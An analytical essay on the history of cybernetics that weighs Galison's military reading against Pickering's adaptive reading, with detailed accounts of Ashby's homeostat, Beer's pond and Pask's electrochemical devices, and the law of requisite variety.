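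It does not answer Taylor's complaint that desire, intention and pain have disappeared. Someone chose the torpedo's target, and the torpedo would pursue a hospital ship in the same way. By calling its purpose intrinsic, Rosenblueth and colleagues left that person out. Galison attributes this omission to the war, in which only the enemy's movements were visible. That may well be why Wiener found the definition natural, but Taylor's criticism would apply just as well if they had developed it in civilian research.

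### Did the war settle what cybernetics meant?

In 1947, the missile researcher asked Wiener for his report on the theory behind the predictor. In his published reply, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), Wiener said that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent. He thought guided missiles could only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately" and would not protect civilians at home. He did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

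During the war, Wiener suggested filling the sky with burning gas to bring down bombers, and setting fire to forests and grain crops. After the atomic bomb, in a letter that Hypothesis reproduces from Galison's article, he described "an acute attack of conscience" and considered giving up science.

Wiener's refusal is poor evidence about cybernetics, though it is good evidence about Wiener. If a science's original purposes don't determine its later ones, its founder's regrets don't either. MIT's press published the report in 1949, and engineers built on it in later work on estimation and control, much of it military. Wiener consulted occasionally for the armed forces until the early 1950s.

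The British cybernetician Alex Andrew gave a more direct denial in *The early days* (2006), a reply to Peter Krieg, who had written in the same journal that alleged military origins strongly influenced the early field. Andrew argued that cybernetics flourished after the war because people were escaping from the frustrations of war work. Young researchers who had learned electronics on radar turned to the nervous system, hoping to understand the brain and treat its diseases. Radar's pulse techniques were ideal for stimulating nerves and recording from them, and finer electrodes allowed recording from single cells. Andrew conceded that Wiener's work on the control of anti-aircraft guns was war-related, and that American military agencies later paid for some research without requiring military applications.

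Andrew is persuasive about motives, but people can keep their old habits when they move to kinder work. The young researchers he describes, who had just come from radar work, also appear in Galison's account, so the two men largely agree on the facts.

In 1994 Galison wrote that the meaning of these ideas was "indissolubly tied to their genealogy", although he also denied that cybernetics was a set of beliefs that followed by logic. In the 2003 interview he allowed for other uses, giving the example of life jackets. He said that the Nazis had developed them in concentration camps, yet nobody who puts one on is endorsing the camps. But he did not think that people could borrow cybernetics as if it had never been part of a military way of organising things. He saw the old pattern returning in the search for terrorists through police, travel and financial records, which makes everyone in those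 records a possible target.

The more defensible version, given in the interview, is that the origins of cybernetics are a reason to look for particular habits in later work, especially studying people without asking them anything, but that each case has to be checked. For example, Wiener brought the mathematics of feedback from gunnery into medicine when he compared gun controls with purpose tremor, but a doctor could still ask the patient what he was reaching for.

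## Ashby's homeostat

The adaptive reading also has a central machine, the homeostat. Ross Ashby was a psychiatrist at Barnwood House, a mental hospital on the outskirts of Gloucester, and had wanted since the mid-1930s to build a machine that adapted the way a brain does. According to the British Library's *Pioneering cybernetics* (2016), he and his laboratory assistant, Denis Bannister, had the homeostat working by 16 March 1948. They built it partly from war-surplus parts. Ashby named it after homeostasis, the physiologists' word for the way a body keeps its temperature and other internal conditions steady.

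Pickering begins his account of Ashby with a *Daily Herald* front page from December 1948 that read "The Clicking Brain Is Cleverer Than Man's". Time's *The Thinking Machine* described the homeostat as a "modest black contraption" that looked like four storage batteries set in a square. Ashby told the magazine that calculating machines merely take orders, whereas his acted on its own.

### The parts

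On top of each of the four units, a magnet with a needle swings on a pivot. A wire attached to the magnet dips into a small trough of water with an electrode at each end. The voltage changes steadily along the trough, so the voltage the wire picks up depends on the magnet's position. An electronic valve turns this voltage into an output current, which is zero when the magnet is centred and grows as it swings away. If the magnet swings to the other side of centre, the current reverses.

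Each unit sends its current to the other three and back to itself, so each receives four currents. These flow through coils that push the unit's magnet one way or the other. A reversing switch on each path sets the direction of the push, and a variable resistor sets its strength. The four units together have 16 paths, and so 32 settings.

With some settings, if someone pushes one magnet aside, all four move briefly and then return to the centre. With others, a slight push grows as it travels round the circuits, and the magnets swing further and further out.

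The last two parts deal with these runaways. When a magnet has swung about 45 degrees, its current is strong enough to close a relay. The relay powers a stepping switch, which changes the settings on that unit's inputs. The switch has 25 positions, and Ashby took the values for them from a published table of random numbers. While the magnet stays beyond 45 degrees, the switch moves to the next position every two or three seconds, and it stops where it is once the magnet comes back.

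Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Running through them all would take about eleven days. In the runs Ashby published, which used one, two or three units, the switches generally reached a stable setting within a few steps.

### From disturbance to recovery

One of these runs used two units. The current from unit 2 to unit 1 passed through unit 1's stepping switch, while Ashby set the path from unit 1 to unit 2 by hand. The computer scientist Steve Battle, in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, gives Ashby's equations in a simple form, which for two such units might look like this:

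rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + a·x₂

rate of change of x₂ = b·x₁ − x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the swings of the two magnets, and the minus terms are each unit's feedback to itself, which pulls its magnet towards the centre. The stepping switch sets a, the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, and the operator sets b, the effect of unit 1 on unit 2. The magnets return to the centre if a × b is less than 1, and move ever further from it if a × b is more than 1.

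Suppose a = −2 and b = 1, so their product is −2. If someone pushes magnet 1 to the right, magnet 2 also moves right, and the current from magnet 2 then pushes magnet 1 back to the left, so the pair is stable.

The operator now reverses the hand switch, so that b = −1 and the product is 2. When magnet 1 drifts to the right, magnet 2 moves left and sends back a current that pushes magnet 1 further right. The swings grow until magnet 1 passes 45 degrees and its relay closes. The stepping switch then moves to a new value, say a = −1.5. The product is now 1.5, so the swings still grow, though more slowly. Two or three seconds later the switch steps again, to a = 0.8. The product is now −0.8, so both magnets return to the centre, the relay opens and the switch stays at that value.

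These values are invented, but Ashby's tracing has the same pattern. After he reversed the hand switch, the first new setting worked. When he reversed it again, the stepping switch needed three moves. Both times, unit 2 ended up pushing unit 1 in the opposite direction from before, which compensated for Ashby's reversal.

Ashby also tried complications he hadn't thought of while designing the machine. In one test he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, so they had to move together. This made three stable units unstable, and their switches stepped until they settled. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the units became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

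### Essential variables and ultrastability

Ashby wanted a definition of survival that an experimenter could check. If a man's hair goes from four inches long to one, little else changes, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Ashby called quantities like blood pressure essential variables. They are closely linked, and an animal survives as long as its behaviour takes none of them outside certain limits.

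In the homeostat, the swings of the magnets represent the essential variables, and 45 degrees represents the limits. A thermostat also keeps a quantity within limits, but only if somebody has wired it correctly. Ashby illustrated the difference with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects it the wrong way round to the ailerons, the flaps that roll an aircraft, it will increase any slight roll until the plane crashes. A homeostat with the same faulty connection would also make the roll worse at first. But once the roll passed the limit, the switches would change the connections until they reached a set that levelled the plane.

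Ashby called this ultrastability. The system has one feedback loop that corrects deviations, and a second that rearranges the first at random whenever a deviation becomes too large. According to Di Paolo (2006), the first loop handles frequent small disturbances, and the second handles occasional lasting changes in conditions.

Ashby thought that living things were ultrastable too. His examples included a rat that the psychologist Mowrer put in a box with an electrified grid for a floor. The rat jumped, squealed and bit the grid until it happened to press a pedal that stopped the current. After about ten trials, it usually went straight to the pedal. Ashby argued that a purely automatic system that kept changing its connections until the shocks stopped would have changed its behavior in the same way.

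Ashby admitted that the homeostat fell short of an animal. After adapting to one set of conditions and then to another, it had to start from scratch if the first set returned, whereas a child who learns two times three doesn't forget two times two. Other failures pleased him, because he was trying to copy the brain and brains fail too. He cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Several times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against the hot stove. A homeostat whose relays closed at the wrong point would be just as defenceless.

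### How long blind search takes

Ashby's most serious difficulty was time. He asked his readers to imagine watching the last digit on the number plates of passing cars, hoping to see the digits 0 to 9 in order. If ten cars in a row must show them, the average wait is ten billion cars. If the watcher may wait for a 0, then a 1, and so on, with other cars passing in between, about a hundred cars are enough.

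He then applied this to a machine with a thousand variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any one second. If they must all become stable at once, the chance in each second is (1/2)¹⁰⁰⁰, and the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If they can do so one after another, with each holding its place while the next begins, the average is 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes. If all thousand search separately at the same time, the last should finish after about eleven seconds. (Ashby printed lower figures for the quicker cases: fifty cars, eight minutes and half a second. He seems to have slipped in working them out, but the argument survives the correction.)

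The same thing happens when one arrangement has to suit several environments. If a random setting has one chance in ten of suiting a given environment, and the machine takes a second on average to find a setting that suits one, it will take about a minute and a half to find a setting that suits three. For twenty, it will take 3.2 billion centuries. Ashby concluded that a homeostat with a hundred units had practically no chance of settling, let alone one with as many units as the ten billion nerve cells he attributed to the human brain.

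The solution was to join the parts loosely, so that one part could keep what it had found while others went on changing. Ashby gave the example of a sea anemone that an experimenter fed on one side of its mouth, alternating scraps of meat with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials the tentacles on that side refused the paper, but those on the other side still accepted it and had to learn separately to refuse it.

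Complete separation would also fail, because most behaviour needs some coordination. A learner driver who tries to change gear may steer towards the pavement, and has to learn to keep gear changes from disturbing the steering while still using both to drive. Ashby therefore proposed a system of many ultrastable parts, which he called multistable. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Multistable System* explains that the parts are weakly linked, either because there are few links or because the parts are often at rest, and that each part adapts to the others as an animal adapts to its surroundings.

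### DAMS

Ashby tried to build such a system from a hundred valves connected at random. He called it the Dispersive and Multistable System, or DAMS. Neon lamps, which light abruptly when the voltage across them reaches a threshold, supplied the sudden changes that the stepping switches had made in the homeostat.

DAMS did not work as Ashby had hoped. *Other Index 4*, his card index to the journal entries on DAMS, records the problems in one-line headings. He took the machine down to make its parts more uniform, tried various patterns of connection, and worried about how many states it could rest in. He noted on one card that its conditions had no "usual" values, which made it harder to understand what it was doing, and on another that it was "too small to show multistability". He neglected it from March 1953 until August 1956. A later card reads "DAMS was built by an ignoramus". *Personal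 Notes*, another part of the index, lists a decision to make a second version.

The arithmetic about loosely joined parts is sound, but DAMS was meant to show that a large machine could use it, and failed. In a 2010 talk, Pickering says the project foundered "in interesting ways". Someone who sees cybernetics as a way of coping with complex systems might be interested in a machine that baffled the man who built it. Ashby seems to have been less pleased. He blamed his own ignorance and planned to build a better machine.

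### What the units know

The best evidence for the adaptive reading is how little information a unit of the homeostat needs. Pickering (2010), in *Sketches of Another Future*, points out that no unit had any information about its environment, meaning the other units. Wiener's predictor relied on statistics of the plane's past path, but a homeostat unit doesn't record its neighbours' past swings or forecast their next ones. Its switch responds only to whether its own magnet has swung too far.

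Pickering calls the machine "ontological theatre" because he thinks it stages a world that nobody can fully know. Ashby's way of working partly reflected the same idea. In 1948 he asked in print how the effort to build an artificial brain would end, and suggested that the simplest way to find out was "to make the thing and see".

Even so, the settled machine's settings do reflect its surroundings. With the glass fibre, the switches stopped at settings that suited the fibre and failed without it. Two of the cards on DAMS suggest how Ashby thought about this. One reads "'Knowing' means controlling", and according to the next, an ultrastable system cannot stop until its "cortex" knows its environment. If knowing just means having settled into a workable arrangement, then the units do come to know each other. Both camps could use the first card, because it treats knowledge as doing rather than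 representing, as Pickering would like, and also as control.

Ashby later made a stronger claim about models. In 1970, Conant and Ashby showed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that, under broad conditions, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the structure of what it regulates. The homeostat doesn't contradict this. It is far from as successful as possible, since a magnet has to swing past its limit before anything changes.

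Ashby's mechanistic view is a bigger obstacle for Pickering. Ashby believed that the homeostat, or an animal together with its environment, was a determinate machine, whose present state fixes what it does next. He explained that such a machine can seem spontaneous to someone who sees only part of it. Someone watching only the homeostat's magnets will see their behavior change suddenly for no visible reason, but could predict the change by also watching the switches. Even the homeostat's random numbers came from a printed table, and Ashby had wired them in before the first run.

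In the homeostat, the unknown is only what a particular observer or unit cannot access. This is a much weaker idea than a world that nobody could ever know, though a unit would have to behave the same way in either case. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, treats Ashby as the person who stretched "the mechanical" to include learning and adaptation, and argues that this helped cause the collapse of cybernetics. On that account, Ashby matters because of how far he extended the idea of a machine, which is nearly the opposite of Pickering's reason for admiring him.

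### The locked unit

In the two-unit run, only unit 1 had a working stepping switch. Ashby held the other path fixed except when he chose to reverse it, so unit 1 had to do all the adapting. Mowrer's rat was in a similar position, since it had to find the pedal and Mowrer did not have to change the floor.

Pickering calls this the asymmetric set-up. In the symmetric one, every unit can change its settings, and they all keep changing until each is within its limits. When one unit is locked, the rest have to find settings that work with it, so the locked unit shapes the outcome without giving any orders.

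Ashby thought of psychiatric treatment as asymmetric. In Pickering's account, the doctor had to stand firm while the patient went through one rearrangement after another until reaching something like normality. In November 1958 Ashby wrote in his journal about what he called Blitz therapy: "LSD, then hypnosis while under it, & ECT while under the hypnosis". ECT is electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure.

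Ashby's card on blitz therapy is in *Other Index 7*, the part of the index where he collected ideas for a possible book on psychiatry. On other cards there, he called treatment "an act of control", described the therapist as the regulator, and wrote that the therapist "must define the goal he wants". The headings contain nothing about the patient's goals.

The homeostat also gave Ashby a more specific reason to be interested in electric shocks. When he repeatedly pushed a magnet the same way, the machine tended to settle into connections that hardly responded. He compared this to habituation, an animal's fading response to something that keeps happening. One of his psychiatric cards suggests that ECT might reverse habituation in a patient. The machine was therefore directly relevant to his medical work. In the preface to his 1956 textbook, he said that his purpose throughout had been to find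 the principles for restoring a sick person to normal function.

Blitz therapy is the strongest evidence in Ashby's work for the domination reading, but it comes from a private note. Pickering describes it as something Ashby imagined, which is not evidence that he ever gave it to anyone. Doctors also didn't need cybernetics to treat patients in this spirit, since they had been using ECT and lobotomy since the 1930s. The homeostat gave Ashby a reason to think that a violent shake-up might do good even if the doctor had no idea which rearrangement the patient needed. That seems to me a frightening lesson to take from a machine that changes its settings blindly. The homeostat can go through nine bad settings before it reaches a good one because its magnets aren't harmed when they swing too far, whereas a patient could be harmed by any of the failed attempts.

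Pickering says that Ashby also pictured war in the asymmetric form. One of the psychiatric cards compares neurosis to two armies struggling. But Ashby pictured social planning symmetrically, with planners and the people they planned for adjusting to each other. He could favour either arrangement using the same theory, and he seems to have been most willing to hold one side fixed in psychiatry, his own profession.

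A locked unit can represent a tyrant, but the same wiring could equally represent winter or a tide that carries a ship off course. We wouldn't say that a sailor who allows for the tide is dominated by it. The hospital is different because the doctor could adapt to the patient but chooses not to, and the patient may not be free to leave.

### Forty-five degrees

When all four units are unlocked, none of them acts as the doctor, but Ashby, as the designer, has still chosen where the magnets' centres are and how far they can swing before the relays close. The units can change almost everything about how they affect one another, but they cannot move the centres or the limits. The magnets therefore always return to the same place, whereas the owners of the fishing boat could change their destination.

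An animal's limits come from its species, but in a hospital or a factory someone has to decide what counts as being within limits. Setting the limits is therefore a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the homeostat as a model of a free society than it is for Ashby's biology.

Grey Walter, whose own robots wandered about the floor, mocked the homeostat because its magnets kept returning to a resting position. He nicknamed it *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine, and compared it to a cat or dog by the fire that stirs only when disturbed, then finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep.

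Part of the answer is Ashby's point that a system can be steady without being idle. A steam engine running at constant speed is working hard, and so is a muscle under constant tension. The rest is that the cat will eventually get hungry, which pushes an essential variable towards its limit and makes the cat get up. An ultrastable animal could therefore be very busy if its essential variables kept drifting and it had to act to correct them. The homeostat's magnets had no such needs, so Walter's joke is fair as a description of the machine itself.

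Battle later ran a two-unit homeostat in software on a small wheeled robot, with the level of light from a lamp as its main essential variable. If the light fell too low, the robot's connections changed at random. Battle counted a set of connections as stable if it lasted a minute. Many of the stable solutions had the robot spinning on the spot, since staying in one place is often the easiest way to keep the light constant. Battle called these degenerate and turned to one in which the robot circled the lamp, driving backwards, about once every 6.7 seconds. He preferred the circling, but both behaviours kept the light above the minimum he had set, so neither triggered a change in the robot's connections.

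## Pickering's reading of British cybernetics as a science of the unknowable

Pickering was a physicist and then a historian of physics before he came to the homeostat. In the late 1990s he began to suspect that cybernetics was a different kind of science. He recalls in *Pickering's Cybernetics* (2025), a talk to the Cybernetics Society, that he soon tired of reading about thermostats and steam-engine governors, and that he didn't enjoy Wiener's books either. He found what he wanted in the work of Ashby, Walter, Beer, Pask and Bateson.

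The argument of *The Cybernetic Brain* starts from Beer's claim that some systems are "exceedingly complex", which Pickering takes to mean that nobody can ever fully know them and that people can get along with them only by trial and adjustment. The British cyberneticians built machines and organisations that worked in this way, so Pickering concludes that their work embodied an ontology, an account of what the world is made of and how it behaves. In this ontology, the world consists of lively things that keep acting on one another and can always surprise us, whereas the world of physics, as he describes it, consists of things with fixed properties that scientists can discover.

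Pickering calls this ontology performative because it is about what things do rather than how people picture them. He also calls it nonmodern, a word from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, because it doesn't divide the world into people who know and control and things that are passive.

### Beer's fifteen examples

Beer sorted systems into three classes in his first book, *Cybernetics and Management* (1959). *Stafford Beer*, a chapter of *The Cybernetic Brain*, lists his examples. A window catch and the tossing of a penny are simple. The planets, a digital computer and industrial profitability are complex but in principle knowable and predictable. The economy, the brain and the company are exceedingly complex. Beer thought it unreasonable to imagine that anyone would ever fully describe an economy.

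In a 2010 talk, Pickering gives two reasons why we might fail to understand a system. It may be too complicated for anyone to grasp fully, or it may keep changing, so that today's knowledge goes out of date. The second reason is more interesting because better records don't help. Pickering (2006), in *The Science of the Unknowable*, quotes Beer's complaint that most firms drive flat out with their eyes on the rear-view mirror.

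Neither reason makes knowledge useless, though. Nobody fully knows the atmosphere, but forecasters can still predict rain well enough to be useful. Beer treated exceedingly complex systems as only one kind of system, and he put twelve of his fifteen examples in the classes that people can know. Pickering says in the 2010 talk that the world "just is made up of" exceedingly complex systems, which is a much bigger claim and seems to be his own.

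### From the mangle to the theatre

Pickering had worked out much of this before he read the cyberneticians. In *Cybernetics in Action*, M. Beatrice Fazi traces it to *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), in which he contrasted two ways of talking about science. In the representational way, scientists only observe and map the world, while in the performative way, they and their materials act on each other. For example, a scientist builds a particle detector, it does something unexpected, she rebuilds it, and it does something else.

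Pickering named this back-and-forth the "dance of agency". Agency here means only the capacity to do things, which the detector has as well as the physicist. In *New Ontologies*, Pickering adds that both partners change during the dance.

Pickering calls the homeostat "ontological theatre", a phrase he uses for any machine or project that acts out a picture of the world. He contrasts the homeostat with the orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system whose planets move on fixed arms, giving viewers the idea of a regular, predictable universe. In the essay *Ontological Theatre*, about Pask's work in the arts, the phrase has two senses. Such a project shows what the world might be like, and it is also an example of what people might build if they believed the world was like that.

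Pickering first found the dance among physicists, who didn't describe their own work that way, and he says he had to read physics "against the grain" to see it. This creates a difficulty when he takes the dance into the later book, because if physicists dance too, the dance can't be what makes cybernetics different. He answers that physicists dance to arrive at fixed entities, while the cyberneticians built the dance into their machines. This is a real difference, but a thermostat also keeps responding to the weather without its designer, and few people would take that as a sign that the world is unknowable.

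### A brain for a steel mill

Pickering argues that the oddity of Beer's attempt to let a pond run a factory shows that "ontology makes a difference". An engineer who thought the world was knowable would have tried to program a computer instead.

In 1960 Beer was head of operational research and cybernetics at United Steel in Sheffield, with more than seventy scientific staff. Industrialists were excited about the automatic factory, in which machines would do all the work and pass materials to one another. Beer objected that it wasn't automatic enough. He compared it to a dog whose spinal cord has lost its connection to the higher brain. The dog keeps its reflexes but can't adapt, and such a factory likewise wouldn't survive a radical change in the market.

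Beer proposed to add the missing brain. One machine would take in figures about the firm and its market and pick out patterns, as the senses do. Another would turn decisions into instructions. The "U-machine", a kind of homeostat, would sit between them and keep rearranging itself until the firm and its market both settled into acceptable states. Until then, either could reject the other's state, which Beer called mutual vetoing.

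Beer's team simulated this scheme at Templeborough Rolling Mills, which made steel rods. They collected nineteen sets of figures, from tons bought to tons requested, and combined them into twelve measures, six mainly of the company and six of its environment. They plotted the results every day on boards in an operations room. Beer also had a way to correct forecasts without finding out why the model was wrong. He compared each forecast with what happened and weighted the next one accordingly. If a model has been predicting 100 tons a day while the mill produces 80, its next prediction of 120 becomes 96.

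The managers acted as the U-machine. Beer looked forward to replacing them in that role and freeing them for what he called "eugenics", deciding which production units should grow and which should die out.

### Water fleas, Euglena and a pond

Beer didn't want to design the U-machine, because a designer needs a blueprint. Ashby had built an imitation of an adapting organism, and Beer thought he might use a real one. According to Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, Beer had already devised a game in 1956 in which coloured lights guided children, move by move, to solve simultaneous equations without knowing it. He also considered using mice, with cheese as the reward, and tried to work out a simple mouse language.

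Beer first tried *Daphnia*, the water flea, in the tank. To make the animals respond to a magnet, he mixed iron filings into the dead leaves they ate. Electromagnets could then send signals into the tank, and changes in its electrical properties would serve as the output. But the animals left some filings uneaten, and these accumulated in the water as tiny magnets that broke up any pattern that began to form.

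Beer then tried *Euglena*, a single-celled organism that swims towards light and turns away when the light gets too strong. A lamp supplied the input and a photocell measured how much light came through. Millions of *Euglena* in a tank offered an enormous range of behaviour, but they had "a distressing tendency to lie doggo", and he failed to breed a livelier strain.

A colleague, Dr Gilbert, suggested using a whole ecosystem. Beer filled a large tank with samples from ponds in Derbyshire and Surrey, containing hydra, water fleas, a leech and many microbes. He connected it by lamp and photocell as before. In 1962 he reported that he tinkered with it "from time to time in the middle of the night". Bird and Di Paolo say that its feedback was too ambiguous for it to control anything.

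### The ear in the dish

Pask had better luck with chemistry. He put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current through it. Iron threads grew between the electrodes where the current was strongest. Each thread conducted better than the liquid around it, so it carried more of the current as it grew. Threads that carried none dissolved back into the acid. Pask limited the total current, so the threads competed for it. The dish also had a simple memory. If Pask changed the pattern of currents for a while and then restored it, the threads tended to grow back as they had been.

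One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and Beer cut pieces out of some threads and watched them regrow. They wanted to try something harder that no designer had provided for, so they tested whether the dish could learn to respond to sound. They hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street to pick up the dawn traffic, and rewarded the dish with extra current. Beer remembered Pask looking into the dish and saying solemnly, "It's growing an ear". Pask later reported a network that responded to a tone of 50 hertz and, with more training, could distinguish it from one of 100 hertz. He grew others that detected magnetism or changes in acidity.

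This is remarkable if it happened as they described, because Pask chose what to reward but didn't design the sensor. But the evidence is thin. Beer published his account of the night in 2001 and couldn't remember exactly how they had given the reward. Bird and Di Paolo found the experimental details unclear and know of no independent replication. They cite later work that makes the idea more plausible. In 1997 Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary program to rewire a chip until it could distinguish tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz, without the clocks or timing circuits an engineer would have used. Bird and Paul Layzell later described an evolved circuit that had become a radio.

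Beer thought such devices had an advantage over digital computers, which produce a printout that somebody then has to act on. "You do not want the answer," he told a conference in 1960. "What you do want is to use this answer." This is Pickering's best textual support for a contrast between representing and performing. The remark fits the dish better than the steel mill, where the pond would have sat between two large banks of statistics.

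### Why the work stopped

Beer did this research in his spare time, and his daughter Vanilla remembers weekend walks to collect pond water. In 1962 he wrote that the research needed an endowed project, but it never got one. Pickering points out that the electronic computer wouldn't have got far either if a handful of hobbyists had been left to develop it. He thinks the work failed "not on any point of principle" but because it was difficult in practice to connect a living system to a factory. In 2010 he described this difficulty as one of "getting ponds to care about us".

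But connecting the pond to the mill seems to be most of the problem. A pond keeps itself going whether or not the mill sells its steel rods. To make it respond to the mill, Beer would have had to make trouble at the mill disturb the pond, perhaps by dimming its lamp whenever orders fell. He would also have had to make the pond's response help sell rods. The algae might just drift into the brightest corner, much as Battle's robot kept its light constant by spinning on the spot. Beer would have needed to know a good deal about which responses were useful, and working that out is the kind of design work he had hoped to avoid. He hadn't even settled which essential variable the U-machine was supposed to protect.

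Pickering is more convincing about what would have followed if the pond had worked. Pask expected a biological computer to have its own style of management, unlike any human manager's, and thought people would have to find out whether they could live with it. That would have been mutual adjustment, at least between the managers and the pond, but the steelworkers had no part in it. In an interview with Davenport (2021), in *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain*, Pickering concedes that Beer had a "rather uncritical vision" of a factory with no human workers.

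### What the reviewers objected to

In *Is the Network a Brain?*, Goodwin finds the book close to awe-inspiring but reports that the writer Evgeny Morozov called it "awful".

In a hostile review summarised by Goodwin, the historian of economics Mirowski complained that Pickering ignored the computer and passed over the economist Friedrich Hayek. He called Beer "a slightly wackier Herbert Simon", after the American pioneer of both management theory and AI. He also noted that the US Office of Naval Research had funded Pask for fifteen years.

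Hayek's absence from Pickering's account matters. Hayek argued that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and that governments should therefore leave prices to the market. Beer also thought an economy too complex for anyone to know, yet he went to work for a socialist government. The belief that a system is unknowable therefore doesn't determine a person's politics, though Pickering tends to write as if it favoured freedom.

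Pickering calls the book "very much my own history" and admits that it isn't a survey. This is a fair answer to anyone who misses a favourite cybernetician, but a weaker one to the objection that some of his chosen men's work fits his thesis badly. Examples are Ashby's belief that his machine was fully determinate and his later theorem with Conant, which ties good regulation to models.

Fazi's objections are more philosophical. She finds Pickering's notion of ontology vague, since he says little about how "performativity" changes what exists, and she doubts that representation and performance are such strict opposites. Her example is computing, where a program is a piece of notation that also makes a machine do something. The lines on the boards in the operations room at Templeborough were also representations that managers acted on.

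Pickering is open about having given up detachment. His earlier books followed the usual rule in his field, that a historian of science shouldn't care whether the science is true. In the 2010 talk he says of the cyberneticians, "I've gone native", though he still wants to tell the truth about them as best he can. His enthusiasm leads him to take seriously work that a more detached historian might have dismissed as a joke, such as a leech in a tank. It also makes him generous in judging failures, and he should have been more critical of the pond.

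The tradition had little influence even within cybernetics, as Goodwin points out. Pickering attributes this to its never having had a secure base. Its members were often amateurs in the sense that no institution held them to account, which gave them room for imagination but left the next generation without jobs. Beer helped set up a cybernetics department at Brunel University in the 1960s, but it closed in the early 1980s. The engineers and military planners in Galison's domination reading had far more money and influence than the people Pickering describes, though this doesn't show that Pickering has misread the machines.

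### "I made up my own story"

Pickering granted much of this himself in his talk at Loughborough in the summer of 2025. He described his search for the common essence of the cyberneticians' writings as "a mad project". Cybernetics has no more of an essence than physics, he said, because each man was doing his own thing. "I made up my own story of what they had in common", he said, and it included only some of their work. None of the cyberneticians stated this story in their writings. They never used the word "ontology", and even Beer, who wrote about exceedingly complex systems, only "got close".

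This goes well beyond Pickering's admission in the book that he had chosen his favourites. *The Nonmodern Ontological Theatre* (2018), a sympathetic review in *Constructivist Foundations*, had described the ontology as a necessary component of cybernetic projects, but on his later account a historian brought it to them. He still thinks his story "goes down to a more fundamental level" than the texts he drew it from. This claim is hard to test, because he has said that work which doesn't fit is not part of the story.

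He was also more willing to accept criticism of cybernetics as a science of control. In the book he had gone out of his way to answer the charge that it is a science of policing, "but maybe I shouldn't have". The Cybernetics Society had recently launched a series called *Badlands* to win the subject a wider audience, and the first instalment was about policing the internet. He concluded that cybernetics "can be police-science", though people can also use it to criticise and to build.

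After these concessions, the adaptive reading is a claim that some people, some of the time, built things worth imitating, and no longer a claim about what cybernetics essentially was. Historians who see cybernetics as a science of domination could accept this without giving up anything they have said about air defence. The new claim is also more useful, because anyone can look at a new project that imitates those things and judge whether the imitation did any good.

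### Floods and fires

In *Acting with the World* (2025), Pickering looks for such projects among people who mostly don't call themselves cyberneticians. He distinguishes acting on nature, which means imposing a plan, from acting with it, which means finding out what a river or forest tends to do and adapting to it. He calls the first "enframing", a term he takes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger.

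Pickering's main example, in the essay *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene* (2025), is the Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River. Engineers completed the dam in 1963. It held back the water and generated electricity as they intended, but it also trapped sediment, so sandbanks downstream eroded and native fish declined. In 1983 the operators had to make a large emergency release of water, and found that the flood rebuilt some of the sandbanks. They began flooding the river deliberately, measuring the effects and adjusting the next release. The new sandbanks kept washing away, so the operators timed the floods for periods when heavy rain had filled two tributaries, the Paria and the Little Colorado, with sediment. This worked better, although the banks still erode between floods and the operators have to keep repeating them.

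Pickering says that the operators act "just like Ashby's homeostats". They do try something, look at the result and try again, but they don't choose the next step blindly, as a homeostat does. They worked out that the river was short of sediment and went to find some. Pickering accepts that they use measurements and models, and describes the models as revisable guides to "seeing in the dark". That view of models is sensible, and it gives knowledge a larger role than it had in the pond.

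Pickering also talks of finding out "what nature wants to do", but a river doesn't want anything. People wanted the Colorado's sandbanks and native fish back, and they still wanted electricity. Managing the river was like steering a ship skilfully towards a port that people had chosen.

Fire is a stronger example for Pickering. When fire services put out every small blaze, dead wood builds up until a fire starts that nobody can stop. Before European settlement, Aboriginal Australians prevented large fires by lighting frequent small ones, timed to suit the wind, weather and vegetation. The burning also encouraged the plants and animals they wanted. Pickering stresses that they did this without science. But they could hardly have done it without knowing the country extremely well, so the example is a better argument against distant planners than against knowledge.

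Pickering accepts that ordinary control often works. Antibiotics kill bacteria, and he remarks that dams are "pretty easy to calculate". But he worries about side effects, which he thinks grow with our power over nature.

In the Dutch project Room for the River, the side effects fall on particular people. After centuries of holding back the Rhine, engineers moved or partly removed some of the dykes so that the land could absorb minor floods. Farmers there now live on raised mounds and work the surrounding fields when they aren't flooded. Pickering admires this as a return to living with the river, but someone had to decide whose fields would flood.

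## Ashby's law of requisite variety

Calling a system exceedingly complex, as Beer did, does not specify how much it can still be controlled. Ashby (1956) had already given an exact answer in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He measured a system's variety by counting the states it can take, and proved that a regulator with few responses cannot hold an outcome steady against many disturbances. He called this the law of requisite variety. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes it as perhaps the most famous principle of cybernetics and adds that some people would say it is the only successful one.

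### Six kinds of weather, two settings

Ashby presented the law as a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator. D moves first and picks a row of a table. R sees the move and picks a column. The entry where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R's goal is to make the outcomes vary as little as possible.

A greenhouse with one heater is an example of this game. Suppose the temperature outside is always a whole number of degrees from 10 to 15, and the heater adds 3 degrees when it is on. The table gives the temperature inside.

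| Outside | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 11 | 11 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 15 |
| 13 | 13 | 16 |
| 14 | 14 | 17 |
| 15 | 15 | 18 |

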